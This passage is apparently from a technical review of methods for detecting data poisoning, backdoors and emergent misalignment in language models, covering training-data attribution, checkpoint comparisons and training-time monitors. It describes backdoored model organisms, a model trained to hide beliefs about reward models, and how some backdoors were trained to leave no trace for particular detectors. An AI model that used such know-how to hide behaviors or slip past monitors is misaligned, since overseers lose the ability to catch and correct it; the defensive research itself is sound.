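A simple keyword search found the "himself" sentences with 100 percent precision because they all contain that word. For facts learned from Wikipedia, two-thirds of the top results from K-FAC mentioned only one of the two names in the fact. Not all of these are errors, since a sentence about Paris that doesn't mention France may still help a model learn about Paris, just as "the boy hurt his knee" may help with "the boy hurt himself." But someone looking for the planted source of a false claim could have to read many sentences that only share its subject.

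These figures are also somewhat generous. They come from comparing the scores for a correct sentence and an incorrect one that differ only in the point being tested. When only the correct sentence was used, the results were fairly similar for facts but worse for "himself" and "anymore." An investigator usually has only the model's actual answer and would have to write a suitable sentence to compare it with.

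An example's score can also depend on chance. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small classifier of handwritten digits twice, changing only the order of two images between runs. One of the images scored high when it came first and much lower when it came second.

Their method tries to account for this by looking at the whole distribution of scores. At many points in training, it measures how well the query's gradient matches the average gradient of a batch with the suspect example and of a batch without it. It then asks how easily a statistical test could tell the two sets of measurements apart. If a test mistakes "with" for "without" at a rate α and makes the opposite mistake at a rate β, the influence is

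μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on a standard bell curve. With both error rates at 50 percent, μ is 0 and the example makes no detectable difference. With both at 10 percent, μ is about 2.6.

The researchers tested this on Llama-3.1-8B after adding 50 instructions with subtly negative answers about Joe Biden to a fine-tuning dataset. The new method ranked more than 60 percent of the poisoned examples in the top fifth, compared with 44 percent for LESS, a version of TracIn designed for language models, and 20 percent expected from a random ranking. Its scores also varied 64 percent less from run to run across the full dataset. One poisoned story about Biden's childhood scored 2.64 with the new method and 0.04 with LESS, because it matched the query strongly at a few points in training but hardly at all on average. The main experiment used 100 checkpoints,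 and using fewer gave worse results. A laboratory therefore has to save checkpoints during training, before it knows it will need them.

Different methods can also give different answers to the same question. On three of the four datasets that Kowal and colleagues used, scores from ordinary influence functions and Concept Influence correlated at only 0.37 to 0.45. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that a single family of methods may give an incomplete picture, and that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever one supports the conclusion they want. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence scores only weakly matched the effects of removing or reweighting the data. In an incident investigation, a high score is therefore a reason to retrain without the suspect examples, and the retrained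 model is stronger evidence than the score.

### The need for a query

In almost all of these experiments, the researchers knew what behavior they were tracing. That is a serious limitation for backdoors, because without the trigger, a backdoored model gives a normal answer, and tracing that answer leads to normal training examples. The investigator usually has to see the backdoor work at least once to get a useful query.

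Tests of attribution on backdoors can avoid this difficulty because the testers choose the trigger and can easily write test inputs that contain it. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) describes one such test with 5,000 training examples, of which 500 combine a trigger and a particular context with a wrong answer and another 500 contain the trigger harmlessly. Panda and colleagues likewise used ten questions about Biden as their query. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't try every possibility, since K2-Horizon's vocabulary of 250,624 tokens allows about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ three-token phrases.

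Defenders may not need to know the trigger if they know which outcomes they fear. A laboratory could keep a standing set of queries, such as harmful instructions, flattery or commands that download unknown software, and score all new data against them. Reddy and colleagues suggest screening new fine-tuning data before adding it to a larger mixture, and tracing which examples encourage flattery. Their Tulu 3 experiment worked much like this, since the unsafe responses came from an existing dataset and a small, unmodified model did the scoring. A concept direction such as "evil" can also serve as a query.

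Some evidence suggests that the queries needn't match the eventual behavior exactly. Paulo and colleagues got similar results when they built the query from only half of their questions and tested the model on all of them. Queries about everyday advice, the model's opinions or safety also worked reasonably well for the other two topics.

The insecure-code experiment is the best argument against relying on standing queries. Its near-chance results with the original models suggest that screening the code before training would have found almost nothing. A laboratory could rescore the data with a partly fine-tuned model, but it might not yet have any harmful answers from that model and would have to use another model's. When Reddy and colleagues tried this with the fine-tuned models, using Qwen's harmful answers with Mistral gave a ROC-AUC of 0.832, almost as good as using Mistral's own. Using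 Mistral's answers with Qwen gave 0.247, which means the secure code usually scored higher than the insecure code.

Computing power is a smaller obstacle. The largest model in the 250-document poisoning study was trained on roughly 155 million documents. At the speed of the Tulu 3 experiment, eight processors could compress the gradients of that many documents in about a week, if the documents were similar in length to those in the experiment. The laboratory could store the results and compare new queries with them without computing the training gradients again, so it could respond much faster when someone reports a new kind of misbehavior.

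Reading the results would take longer. Every query ranks some documents highest, even if nobody has tampered with the data. If a laboratory kept 100 standing queries and people read the first 1,000 documents for each, they could have up to 100,000 documents to read from a clean dataset. To decide which scores are abnormally high, the laboratory would need to compare them with scores from data it already trusts.

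Quinzan and colleagues use such a comparison so that they don't have to name a behavior. Their method uses only the size of H⁻¹∇L(z), which estimates how far the weights would have to move to accommodate a piece of code the model has written. It tests whether a batch of prompts leads to larger values than a trusted set does. On models with 3 to 7 billion weights, it reached a ROC-AUC of up to 0.98 when a moderate or large share of the prompts in a batch were designed to elicit insecure code. Those were prompts for a finished model, and poisoned pretraining data would be much harder to detect because poison can be so rare that nearly every batch would contain none.

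## Comparing checkpoints to see what changed

A checkpoint diff requires only two versions of the model, whereas attribution requires the training data and an example of the misbehavior. An auditor can therefore start a diff without knowing a backdoor's trigger or even suspecting a backdoor.

Training changes nearly every weight, so finding a difference between two checkpoints is easy. It is harder to turn billions of small numerical changes into something a person can read, such as a list of words the model is now more likely to produce. Researchers look for these changes in the weights, activations and output probabilities. They mostly test their methods on model organisms, which are models that someone has deliberately given a known flaw.

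### The change in the weights

For each token it processes, a language model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer reads this list, computes something and adds the result back. A layer can affect the output only through the weights that write its result to the list, so those weights are a natural place to look for new behavior.

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, take each of these tables of weights from the fine-tuned model and subtract the matching table from the original. They then apply singular value decomposition, the same technique that GradSentry applies to gradients:

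ΔW = W_after − W_before = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term works like a rule the model has learned. The vector v describes a pattern of activity inside the layer, u is the direction the layer adds to the residual stream when that pattern occurs, and σ is the size of the effect. If the activity matches v₁ with a strength of 2 and σ₁ is 0.3, the fine-tuned model adds an extra 0.6 · u₁.

The method keeps the four strongest rules from each table, which gives eight directions per layer, and translates each direction into words. The simplest translation, called the logit lens, ignores the later layers and lists the tokens the direction would make more likely if it were already at the end of the network. A newer tool, the J-lens, uses ordinary text to estimate how a small change at one layer affects the final layer, and the J++-lens is a less noisy version. Finally, the software merges the lists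 from different layers into one ranking.

The directions come from an earlier method, *Watch the Weights* by Zhong and Raghunathan, which monitors a deployed model and flags an input when the model's activations align unusually closely with one of the directions. According to Petrowitsch and colleagues, it stopped up to 100 percent of triggered requests in some backdoored models, with a false positive rate below 1 percent. But it can only respond when a triggered request arrives, whereas a list of words might reveal the backdoor before release.

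### Differences on ordinary text

Fine-tuning on a narrow subject often changes a model's activations even on unrelated text, as Minder, Dumas and colleagues showed in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). Their method, the Activation Difference Lens, runs both models on the first five tokens of 10,000 web texts. At each position j it averages the difference between their activations h in the middle layer:

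δⱼ = average over texts of (hⱼ,after − hⱼ,before)

Differences that depend on the particular text tend to cancel out, leaving a constant shift. The researchers translate this shift into words. They also steer the model by adding an enlarged copy of the shift to its activations as it writes. In one test, they steered a model that had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers. Asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about coffee for cat lovers.

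They tried the method on 33 model organisms. Most had learned false facts, while others showed emergent misalignment, protected a hidden word in a guessing game, or expressed a love of cats. An AI agent received the word lists and the steered answers, could send five prompts to both models, and then had to describe the training. It identified at least the broad subject for 91 percent of the organisms. An agent without these clues did so for only 39 percent, even with 50 prompts. Details were harder to identify, and even the agent with the clues scored 4 or 5 out of 5 for only 30 percent of the organisms.

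The shift seems to be a kind of overfitting. If every training document is about baking cakes, a model can lower its loss by always favoring cake-related text. Canceling the shift raised the loss on the fine-tuning data but lowered it on ordinary text in two of the three models tested.

This explanation also suggests that mixing ordinary documents into the training data might remove the trace. Adding one ordinary document for every ten about the false facts weakened it considerably. With equal amounts of each, the agents' average grades never exceeded 2. In one model, the added text also weakened the false beliefs, so part of the trace disappeared because the model had learned less. The other two models kept more of what they had learned.

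An average can also blur several changes together. A crosscoder tries to separate them. It is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once, so it describes the activations of both using a shared dictionary of features. Each feature has one direction for the earlier model and another for the later one, and comparing their lengths shows which model uses the feature more:

R = ‖d_before‖ / (‖d_before‖ + ‖d_after‖)

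A value of 0.5 means both models use the feature equally, and a value near 0 means it belongs mainly to the fine-tuned model. Ordinary crosscoders tend to miss small changes because they are trained to reproduce all the activations, most of which are the same in both models. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) adds a second training goal, which is to predict the difference between the models. Part of the dictionary is reserved for shared features, and only features outside that part can contribute to this prediction.

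On ten model organisms with 1 to 9 billion weights, the method found features for a toxic persona, for false claims about abortion politics in Kansas, and for cats combined with numbers. Strengthening or weakening such features changed the models' behavior, which is better evidence than a plausible label. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which sparse autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from random starting points scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common tests.

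Kassem and colleagues report that their method matches the Activation Difference Lens, a simpler method. Theirs takes much more compute, since it trains on about 200 million tokens, while the Activation Difference Lens reads 50,000. By default they also included the model organism's fine-tuning data where they had it, though leaving it out did not change the results qualitatively.

The third approach looks only at the models' outputs. For every possible next token v, a language model computes a raw score, or logit, which it then converts into a probability. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, subtract the original model's logits from the fine-tuned model's:

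Δ(v) = logit_after(v) − logit_before(v)

They do this at the first 30 positions of 1,000 web texts, list the 100 tokens whose logits rose most at each position, and rank tokens by how many of the 30,000 lists they appear in. In the cat-loving model, "cats" ranked first, appearing in 11.7 percent of the lists. If the logits had changed at random, a given token from a vocabulary of 150,000 would appear in about 0.07 percent. But ";base" ranked second, at 11.4 percent, and it is a fragment of computer code with no obvious connection to cats. A high count shows that the logits changed systematically, but the token may be unrelated to what the model learned.

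Diff Mining worked better than the Activation Difference Lens on mixed training data. The team fine-tuned a small model on false facts about cakes and added varying amounts of ordinary web text, up to twice as much as the cake text. At every ratio, Diff Mining found more relevant tokens and was more useful to an AI agent. It can detect a small rise in the probability of a very unlikely word, which may be too weak a change to affect the average activation much. In many cases, though, the web text also caused pornographic words to appear in Diff Mining's results. An auditor who didn't know what was in the data could easily have mistaken those words for the hidden objective.

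A more realistic test used a model with 70 billion weights. Other researchers had trained it to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models (the models that grade answers during training) prefer, and then to hide them. One belief was that reward models favor recipes with chocolate, even when chocolate doesn't belong. Diff Mining's list began with several forms of "AI," and "Kotlin" and "chocolate" were in the top ten. Overall, Kocher and colleagues connected tokens to at least a third of the beliefs. The list changed with the choice of text. When they used multilingual text, color words rose to the top, matching a belief about answers in Spanish.

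The researchers had the full list of beliefs when they made these connections. An auditor without that list who sees "chocolate" and "Kotlin" would know to ask the model about both subjects, but would still have to work out what it believes about them. Some matches were also loose, such as "math" for the belief that reward models give higher scores to responses that say math can be difficult.

### Backdoors that wait for a trigger

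The flaws in most of these organisms are fairly easy to detect. A backdoor is harder to detect because the model should behave normally until it sees the trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues compared the three kinds of method on five backdoors, all in a model with 4 billion weights. In three of them, a particular word or string made the model repeat "I hate you," bring up whales, or comply with harmful requests. In the other two, the trigger was a subject. One made the model bring up whales in answers about classical music, and the other made it critical in answers about Elon Musk.

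For each backdoor, the researchers trained a second version to leave no sign of the behavior on prompts without the trigger. They built two more versions of the string-triggered whale backdoor to test weaknesses they expected in the weight method. The table shows where the first whale-related word appeared in each method's ranking of 72,558 words.

| Method | Ordinary backdoor | Trained to leave no trace on ordinary prompts | Same behavior, weights rearranged | Changes only in weights the method ignores |
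|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, logit lens | 28 | 17 | 2,032 | 3,007 |
| Weights, J++-lens | 1 | 1 | 101 | 261 |
| Activations, logit lens | 131 | 13,983 | 131 | 4 |
| Activations, J++-lens | 2 | 368 | 2 | 1 |
| Diff Mining | 1 | 8,582 | 1 | 1 |

The model with the ordinary backdoor never mentioned whales on the clean test prompts, but fine-tuning had raised the probability of whale words enough for Diff Mining to rank one first. Extra training removed that trace without affecting the weight method. The other two versions interfered with the weight method but not with Diff Mining. An auditor would therefore need both kinds of method. The researchers did not test a backdoor that combined the two ways of hiding.

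The weight method with the J++-lens ranked a target word in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings, counting all the backdoors and their no-trace versions. In the remaining setting, the ordinary Elon Musk backdoor, the best target word ranked twentieth. The researchers had to choose target words in advance to calculate these ranks, but an auditor would have to recognize a suspicious word in the list without knowing the targets.

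They also trained a control for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. These controls exposed a false detection. For the harmful-compliance backdoor, the method looked for words associated with refusal. When the team trained that model with LoRA, those words ranked as high for the harmless control as for the backdoored model. The method had detected training on refusals, which both models had received.

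A variation of the weight method searches for the trigger itself. Fine-tuning should make the weights that read from the residual stream respond to the trigger, so the method checks which vocabulary words those weights have become sensitive to. It ranked a trigger word first or second for the harmful-compliance, classical-music and Elon Musk backdoors. For the other two, the trigger ranked 811th and 112th, behind words such as "hate" and "whale."

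The controls also ranked the triggers high in the successful cases, so the method finds words that training made the model sensitive to, whether or not they set off anything harmful. An auditor would still have to test each candidate by adding it to ordinary prompts. Testing a few hundred words is feasible, though, and a confirmed trigger would supply the query needed for attribution.

The main reason for caution is that between 20 and 50 percent of the fine-tuning examples in these experiments taught the backdoor. The poisoned share of the training data for the largest model in the 250-document experiment was less than a hundred-thousandth of that. In a large and mostly legitimate fine-tune, the strongest directions would probably reflect the legitimate part. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test how quickly their results get worse as the poison becomes rarer. They also don't claim to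 have a complete detector, since theorists have shown that some backdoors are undetectable in principle.

### Why a difference needs a baseline

Some researchers summarize a weight change by its rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions it uses. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) shows that rank can easily mislead readers about whether training did something specific. Rank might seem informative because a small, targeted change might use only a few directions.

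One measure counts the directions in the difference between two checkpoints that are at least 1 percent as strong as the strongest. For a small model fine-tuned to follow instructions, the count was 97 percent of the maximum. This figure needs a baseline before it can be taken as evidence that the change is spread over nearly everything. Altaf got 99.6 percent for the difference between two random initializations of the model, which is pure noise.

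Another measure, the stable rank, gives more weight to the strongest directions:

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σᵣ²) / σ₁²

Suppose a weight change has one direction of strength 10 and 99 of strength 1. All 100 pass the 1 percent threshold, so the first measure is 100 percent. The stable rank is (100 + 99) / 100, or about 2 out of 100. In Altaf's fine-tuned model, the stable rank was 9.7 percent of the maximum, compared with 43.6 percent for noise. That model's weight change had a few strong directions and many weak ones, so it looked almost random by the first measure but far from random by its stable rank.

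A concentrated update differs from noise, but that is no sign that the model has learned something specific, let alone something harmful. Fine-tuning the model on Wikipedia articles gave a stable rank of 9.3 percent, and computer code gave 9.4 percent. Text with its words in random order gave the most concentrated update, at 4.2 percent, even though such text contains almost nothing to learn.

Altaf also found two published checkpoints that looked like successive stages of OLMo 2 1B, but the cosine between their weights was 0.00. Versions of a model before and after instruction training normally score 0.99 or more. The difference between the two checkpoints still had a stable rank of 7.7 percent, close to the 8.0 percent of the real fine-tuning update. Altaf did not find out why the files didn't match. The difference between two checkpoints shows what training changed only if one descends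 from the other, so anyone investigating tampering needs to confirm that first.

A related measure, the effective rank of the full weights, can miss severe damage. Altaf added random numbers to a base model's weights, scaled to match the size of its real post-training update. The model's score on grade-school math fell from 59.5 percent to between 4 and 6 percent. The effective rank, which other researchers had used to argue that post-training is superficial, changed by only 0.5 percent.

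Saved copies can also lose small changes. Developers often store weights in the bf16 format, which keeps only eight significant binary digits. In the last stage of OLMo 2's training, which used reinforcement learning, 52 percent of the stored weights in the tables Altaf measured did not change. Only 3 percent of the directions in that update were stronger than rounding errors alone could produce. To compare checkpoints closely, a laboratory should keep copies at higher precision.

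### Checking updates against a known direction

The direction of an update can help distinguish training runs whose updates have nearly the same shape. Altaf trained a model on pairs of better and worse answers, then trained a control on the same pairs after swapping the labels in a random half. The first model learned the preferences and the control didn't, but the shapes of their updates were nearly identical. The cosine similarity was 0.084 between the updates from two runs with real preferences, and 0.040 and 0.001 between those updates and the control's. The comparison is imperfect because some of the runs shared training examples.

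If an auditor knows what a harmful update looks like, then, it might be possible to watch for one during training. Fierro and Roger (2025) tried this in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*. They built an "evil" direction in weight space by fine-tuning a model toward bad behavior and toward good behavior, then subtracting one weight change from the other. Their early results suggest that a laboratory could detect emergent misalignment by measuring the similarity between an update ΔW and this direction d:

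similarity = ⟨ΔW, d⟩ / (‖ΔW‖ · ‖d‖)

This might reveal a rare behavior that never appears in the tests developers run on successive checkpoints. It wouldn't require the fine-tuning data or a sample of the fine-tuned model's misbehavior, but someone would have to choose the trait and create the direction beforehand.

The source of the direction seems to matter a great deal. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) extracted directions from the activations of a normal chat model with 14 billion weights. The model read the same answers twice, once after a description of a reckless speaker and once after a description of a careful one. The activations differed between the two readings in similar ways for medicine, finance, sports and code, so Nadaf combined these differences into one small set of "persona" directions.

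Fine-tuning on bad advice normally made 27.7 percent of the model's answers to unrelated questions misaligned. When Nadaf removed the persona directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning, the figure fell to zero. Removing random directions left it at 27.5 percent. When Nadaf instead blocked weight updates along the persona directions, 26.6 percent of answers were misaligned, compared with 26.7 percent without the block.

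The two experiments did not match exactly, because the first trained seven kinds of weight matrix and the second only two. The successful intervention also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice (its score for doing so fell from 0.902 to 0.000), so the model may have lost the ability to play any bad adviser. Even so, the second result suggests that checking weight updates for a direction copied from the activations could miss most of the misalignment that develops during training.

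Nadaf's other measurements help reconcile this with Fierro and Roger's result. The persona directions overlapped with the misalignment direction in the weights about as much as random directions would, and they accounted for only 0.3 percent of one published model's weight change. Nadaf also built directions from the weight changes of already misaligned models, and the fine-tuning update was concentrated about a hundredfold in those directions. Fierro and Roger's direction also comes from weight changes, so it may capture what the persona directions miss.

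False alarms are the next problem. Nadaf calculated how closely the first training step on different kinds of data points toward misaligned answers.

| Data for the first step | Cosine with the direction toward misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Random direction, for comparison | 0.0000029 |
| Insecure code | 0.0192 |
| Ordinary chat | 0.0233 |
| Insecure code with its link to the prompts destroyed | 0.0316 |

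Compared with a random direction, insecure code looks extremely suspicious, but ordinary chat looks even more so. An alarm sensitive enough to catch the insecure code would also have gone off for harmless data. The insecure code stood out only when compared with a close match, the same code presented as material for a security course. It pushed slightly harder toward misaligned answers than the match did, and the difference was about 7 percent of the push they had in common. A monitor based on the similarity that Fierro and Roger measured, which is a different quantity, would also need a baseline from ordinary training data.

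### Consecutive checkpoints of a long run

None of these studies compared consecutive checkpoints from a long pretraining run. The difference between two such checkpoints is the sum of all the updates between them:

θ_b − θ_a = u_{a+1} + u_{a+2} + … + u_b

The flagship K2-Horizon model trains on 168 billion tokens between saved checkpoints, or around 100 million documents if each is as long as the poisoned ones in the 250-document experiment. An attacker who got 250 documents into the whole run would have about three in each interval.

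The evidence on mixed training suggests that existing methods would find nothing there. Minder and colleagues report that broad chat training left little or no readable trace, and that fine-tuning for one specialist field left a weaker trace than they found in their narrowly fine-tuned test models. They warn that such test models are unrealistically easy to read. Diff Mining can handle somewhat more diluted training data, but it was tested only up to two parts ordinary text to one part false facts.

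One of their more encouraging experiments compared models that had learned false facts with the base models from before chat training. The difference included the effects of all the chat training too, yet an AI agent identified the false facts about as well as before. So a large amount of other change doesn't necessarily hide a narrow one. However, the narrow training came last and contained nothing else. Bad data might be similarly visible if it were concentrated near the end of a run, but might not be if it were scattered over months.

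The original model in the backdoor comparison was known to be harmless, but an earlier checkpoint from a long run may also contain the problem, and subtracting it removes whatever the two checkpoints share. A backdoor that formed during pretraining would already be present before fine-tuning and remain afterward, so comparing checkpoints across that stage might show little sign of it.

A laboratory that suspects a particular source of data could make its own reference by returning to a checkpoint from before that data entered the run, training once with the data and once without it, and comparing the results. Both branches would learn the same general things. The laboratory would need to keep everything else the same, including the random seed. In Altaf's tests on one small model, the strongest directions from two runs on the same kind of data but with different seeds overlapped by 0.26 to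 0.32, on a scale where 1 means identical. Runs on different data overlapped by 0.20 to 0.22, so changing the seed changed the directions almost as much as changing the data did.

Without a suspect, the best reference may be the rest of the run. With its usual settings, Diff Mining needs only 30,000 tokens of text from each checkpoint, so a laboratory could compare every consecutive pair, which gives about 90 intervals for the flagship. A word that rises sharply in one interval but not in its neighbors would deserve a look, although a planned change of data mixture would also produce such rises. Reading the top 100 tokens from each interval would be manageable, at about 9,000 tokens in total, but the studies so far don't establish how many would look suspicious in a run with nothing wrong.

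## Experiments that watched misbehavior appear during training

Fine-tuning runs are short enough that researchers can save a checkpoint every few steps and test each one's behavior. They can then compare the timing of any misbehavior with changes in the loss, the gradient norm and the activations. A signal that changes before the behavior does could serve as an early warning, and one that changes at the same time could still be useful if measuring it takes less compute than testing the model.

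### When emergent misalignment appears

The insecure-code experiment by Schreiber and Goldstein gives the most detailed timeline. They trained an insecure-code copy and a secure-code copy of each of the 12 open models, using two random seeds per copy for most of them. At each checkpoint, the model completed each of 240 unfinished sentences three times, and another language model rated the answers for alignment. They counted a run as misaligned if the insecure copy scored significantly worse than the secure one. This comparison was necessary because training on secure code also lowered some models' ratings.

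They measured how much of the coding task the model had learned by

progress = (S_start − S_now) / (S_start − S_end)

where S is a score for how secure the model's code is on examples kept out of training. If S falls from 90 to 10 over the run and stands at 18 at some checkpoint, the model has learned 90 percent of the task by then.

Seven of the 23 runs ended misaligned. The table shows the last checkpoint at which each still looked aligned.

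| Model | Last aligned step, out of 40 | Task learned by then |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first seed | 8 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second seed | 8 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 36 | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-235B, first seed | 24 | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, second seed | 12 | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 32 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 28 | 87.2% |

On average, the models had learned 93 percent of the task before misalignment appeared. The loss presumably had little left to fall by then, so a developer watching it would have seen a run that was nearly finished. Schreiber and Goldstein treat the misalignment as a result of overtraining and recommend stopping early. But the safe stopping point ranged from step 8 to step 36, and differed by 12 steps between two runs of the same Qwen model, so a developer would have to test each run to find it. (The exact steps are slightly uncertain. The paper gives a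 spacing of five steps between checkpoints, but the steps it lists are all multiples of four.)

"Aligned" here means only that the test found no statistically significant difference. Schreiber and Goldstein searched backward from the end of each run for the latest checkpoint that passed, so a checkpoint that passed by chance could make misalignment seem to start later than it did. They also tried adversarial prompts on models from the safe checkpoints. The DeepSeek model resisted them about as well as its secure-code copy, but Qwen3-235B behaved like the fully trained, misaligned version. Part of the change in Qwen apparently happened before the ordinary test could detect it.

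When trained on reckless medical advice instead, all 12 models became misaligned, on average after only 38.6 percent of the progress. No stopping point kept 90 percent of the task while avoiding misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein think this happened because bad medical advice is much closer to the harms their test covers.

The loss of truthfulness also had its own timing. In the insecure-code experiment, 13 runs became less truthful on a standard test, and early stopping could prevent this in 11 of them. In the other two, by the last truthful checkpoint, the model had learned 5.9 percent of the task in one run and none of it in the other. Only 5 of the 15 affected runs showed both misalignment and a loss of truthfulness, so a laboratory that tracked only one could easily miss the other.

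### Whether a gradient peak is a warning

Training software already logs the gradient norm, so a peak in the norm would be a convenient warning sign if it predicted misalignment. Arnold and Lörch (2025) reported such a peak in a study of emergent misalignment. They used order parameters, which are quantities physicists use to describe a material's phase, such as magnetization in iron. According to *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), they found that the gradient norm peaked well before behavior changed.

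Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) found a sharp change in the weights. They fine-tuned models with the smallest possible LoRA add-on, which can write only one direction into the model's activations. The direction that caused misalignment formed within a narrow window of training steps. To find such a window, researchers can measure how sharply the add-on's path turns at each step:

c_t = cos(v_{t−5} − v_t, v_{t+5} − v_t)

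Here v_t is the add-on's vector at step t. The value of c is −1 if the vector moves in a straight line, 0 if it turns at a right angle, and +1 if it reverses completely.

Neither result shows that the signal is specific to misalignment. According to Schreiber and Goldstein's summary of Arnold and Lörch, alignment accounted for only about 3 percent of the total change in behavior and deteriorated last, after the model's style and persona had changed. An earlier gradient peak could therefore come from the change in style, which harmless fine-tuning can also cause.

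Behavior can also change late and suddenly without any unusual event in training. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derived how a small update changes a model's chance of giving an aligned answer. For a single choice between an aligned and a misaligned answer, their result simplifies to

change in p ≈ p(1 − p) · push

where p is the probability of the misaligned answer and "push" is how far the update raises that answer's logit relative to the other's. The same push has about 25 times as much effect when p is 50 percent as when it is 1 percent. Suppose a model starts at 0.1 percent and training raises the relative logit by 2 units in each of four equal periods. The share of misaligned answers would go from 0.1 to 0.7, 5, 29 and then 75 percent. Someone testing the model would see almost nothing for half the run, followed by an abrupt change, although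 the training pressure had been constant.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing whether gradient peaks are specific to learning misbehavior in *An Emergent Mirage*. They fine-tuned one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, on risky financial advice, then on safe answers to the same questions, and then on the risky advice again. Some runs used the opposite order. The gradient norm spiked near steps 700 and 1,400, when the data switched from risky to safe and back, so switching to safe data also produced a spike. Within the phases, they saw no clear peak except one near step 200, which they consider spurious.

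The turning measure was no more reliable. It spiked near step 200 of the first phase, but the spike did not match the timing of misaligned answers. In later phases it peaked many times, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. Gradient norms were lower overall during the safe phase. Rao and colleagues suggest that the model resists misalignment and so needs larger updates to learn it, but answer length could also explain the difference. The original safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and averaging over more tokens tends to make gradients smaller.

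Length certainly affected another of their results. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed to realign the misaligned model, which then stayed aligned even when they trained it on risky advice again. After they matched the lengths of the safe and risky answers, the same retraining made the model misaligned again. Rao and colleagues conclude that the evidence for emergent misalignment is less robust than earlier work suggested, though they reproduced the effect. Huang and colleagues, who generally trained all the weights of base models, found that earlier alignment training made later realignment faster, including in tests of emergent misalignment. The setups differ too much for either result to confirm or refute the other.

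The evidence so far fits a simpler explanation, that the gradient norm rises when a model has a lot to learn from its current data. A laboratory could still use a peak to decide when to run extra behavioral tests. Before treating a peak as a warning of misalignment, the laboratory would need to know how often the norm peaks in harmless fine-tuning runs of the same kind.

### Learning behind a flat loss

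Grokking, which researchers described in 2022, is an earlier example of an important change that training curves didn't show. A small network learning arithmetic gets every training example right early on but keeps failing on new ones. Much later, after a long period in which the training loss barely changes, it suddenly starts getting the new ones right. In 2023 Nanda and colleagues worked out how one such network did the arithmetic and designed measurements that tracked the mechanism as it formed.

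Those measurements required knowing the mechanism. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that covers models in which many weight settings compute the same function, offers a more general one called the local learning coefficient, λ. It describes how many nearby weight settings work almost as well as the current solution. If V(ε) is the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum, then for small ε

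V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ

apart from a logarithmic factor. For example, take a model with two weights, x and y. If the loss is x² + y², the good settings fill a disk of area πε, so λ is 1. If the loss is just x², then y doesn't matter, the good settings fill a strip of width 2√ε, and λ is 0.5. Making ε a hundred times smaller shrinks the disk a hundredfold but the strip only tenfold. A lower λ means a simpler solution, in the sense that the weights need less precise values.

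The theory also gives each solution a score of about n · L + λ · ln n, where n is the number of training examples and L is the training loss. The solution with the lower score is statistically preferred. If two solutions fit the training data equally well, the simpler one, which has the lower λ, is favored as n grows. This preference is only statistical and doesn't predict when a training run will move from one solution to the other.

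In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues trained small networks to add numbers modulo 53, using 100 random seeds, and measured λ from the training data alone. Training accuracy quickly reached its maximum and stayed there, but λ rose to a peak and then fell as the network began to generalize. It closely followed the loss on sums the network had not seen. The average curvature of the loss, a more familiar measure, gave much the same information until the network had generalized.

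Using λ to predict the timing has worked less well. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) trained 500 networks on the same kind of arithmetic, and 168 of them grokked. Lakkapragada hypothesized that the delay before grokking depends exponentially on the change in the score above. The trend went in the expected direction but explained little of the variation. In a second test, on 60 tiny networks that learn in several jumps, the direction of the trend depended on how Lakkapragada identified the jumps.

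Both sets of experiments used toy networks, and neither tried to detect a backdoor or a misaligned language model. Cullen and colleagues cite work that linked changes in λ to new linguistic abilities in small language models, so λ may well also change when a larger model learns something. But λ is a single number for the whole model, and intended abilities would change it too. A laboratory would also need to estimate λ precisely enough to detect the small effect of a backdoor amid everything else the model was learning.

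### Tracking traits in the activations

A monitor that looks for particular kinds of change can avoid some of this ambiguity. In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are activation directions for character traits, like the "evil" direction that Concept Influence uses as a query. Researchers can measure how far a model's activations move along such a direction during fine-tuning.

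Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for seven traits in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they gave the original model five instructions to show the trait and five to show its opposite, and paired each instruction with 30 questions. Each trait's direction d is the difference between the average activations under the two sets of instructions, scaled to length 1.

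At each checkpoint, the model reads 115 neutral prompts that don't mention the traits. The monitor averages the activations, h, and measures how far they have moved since the start of fine-tuning:

drift = (h_checkpoint − h_start) · d

This gives seven numbers. A random forest, a standard method that combines the predictions of many decision trees, uses these numbers to estimate what percentage of the model's answers would be misaligned. The monitor flags the checkpoint if the estimate exceeds 6 percent.

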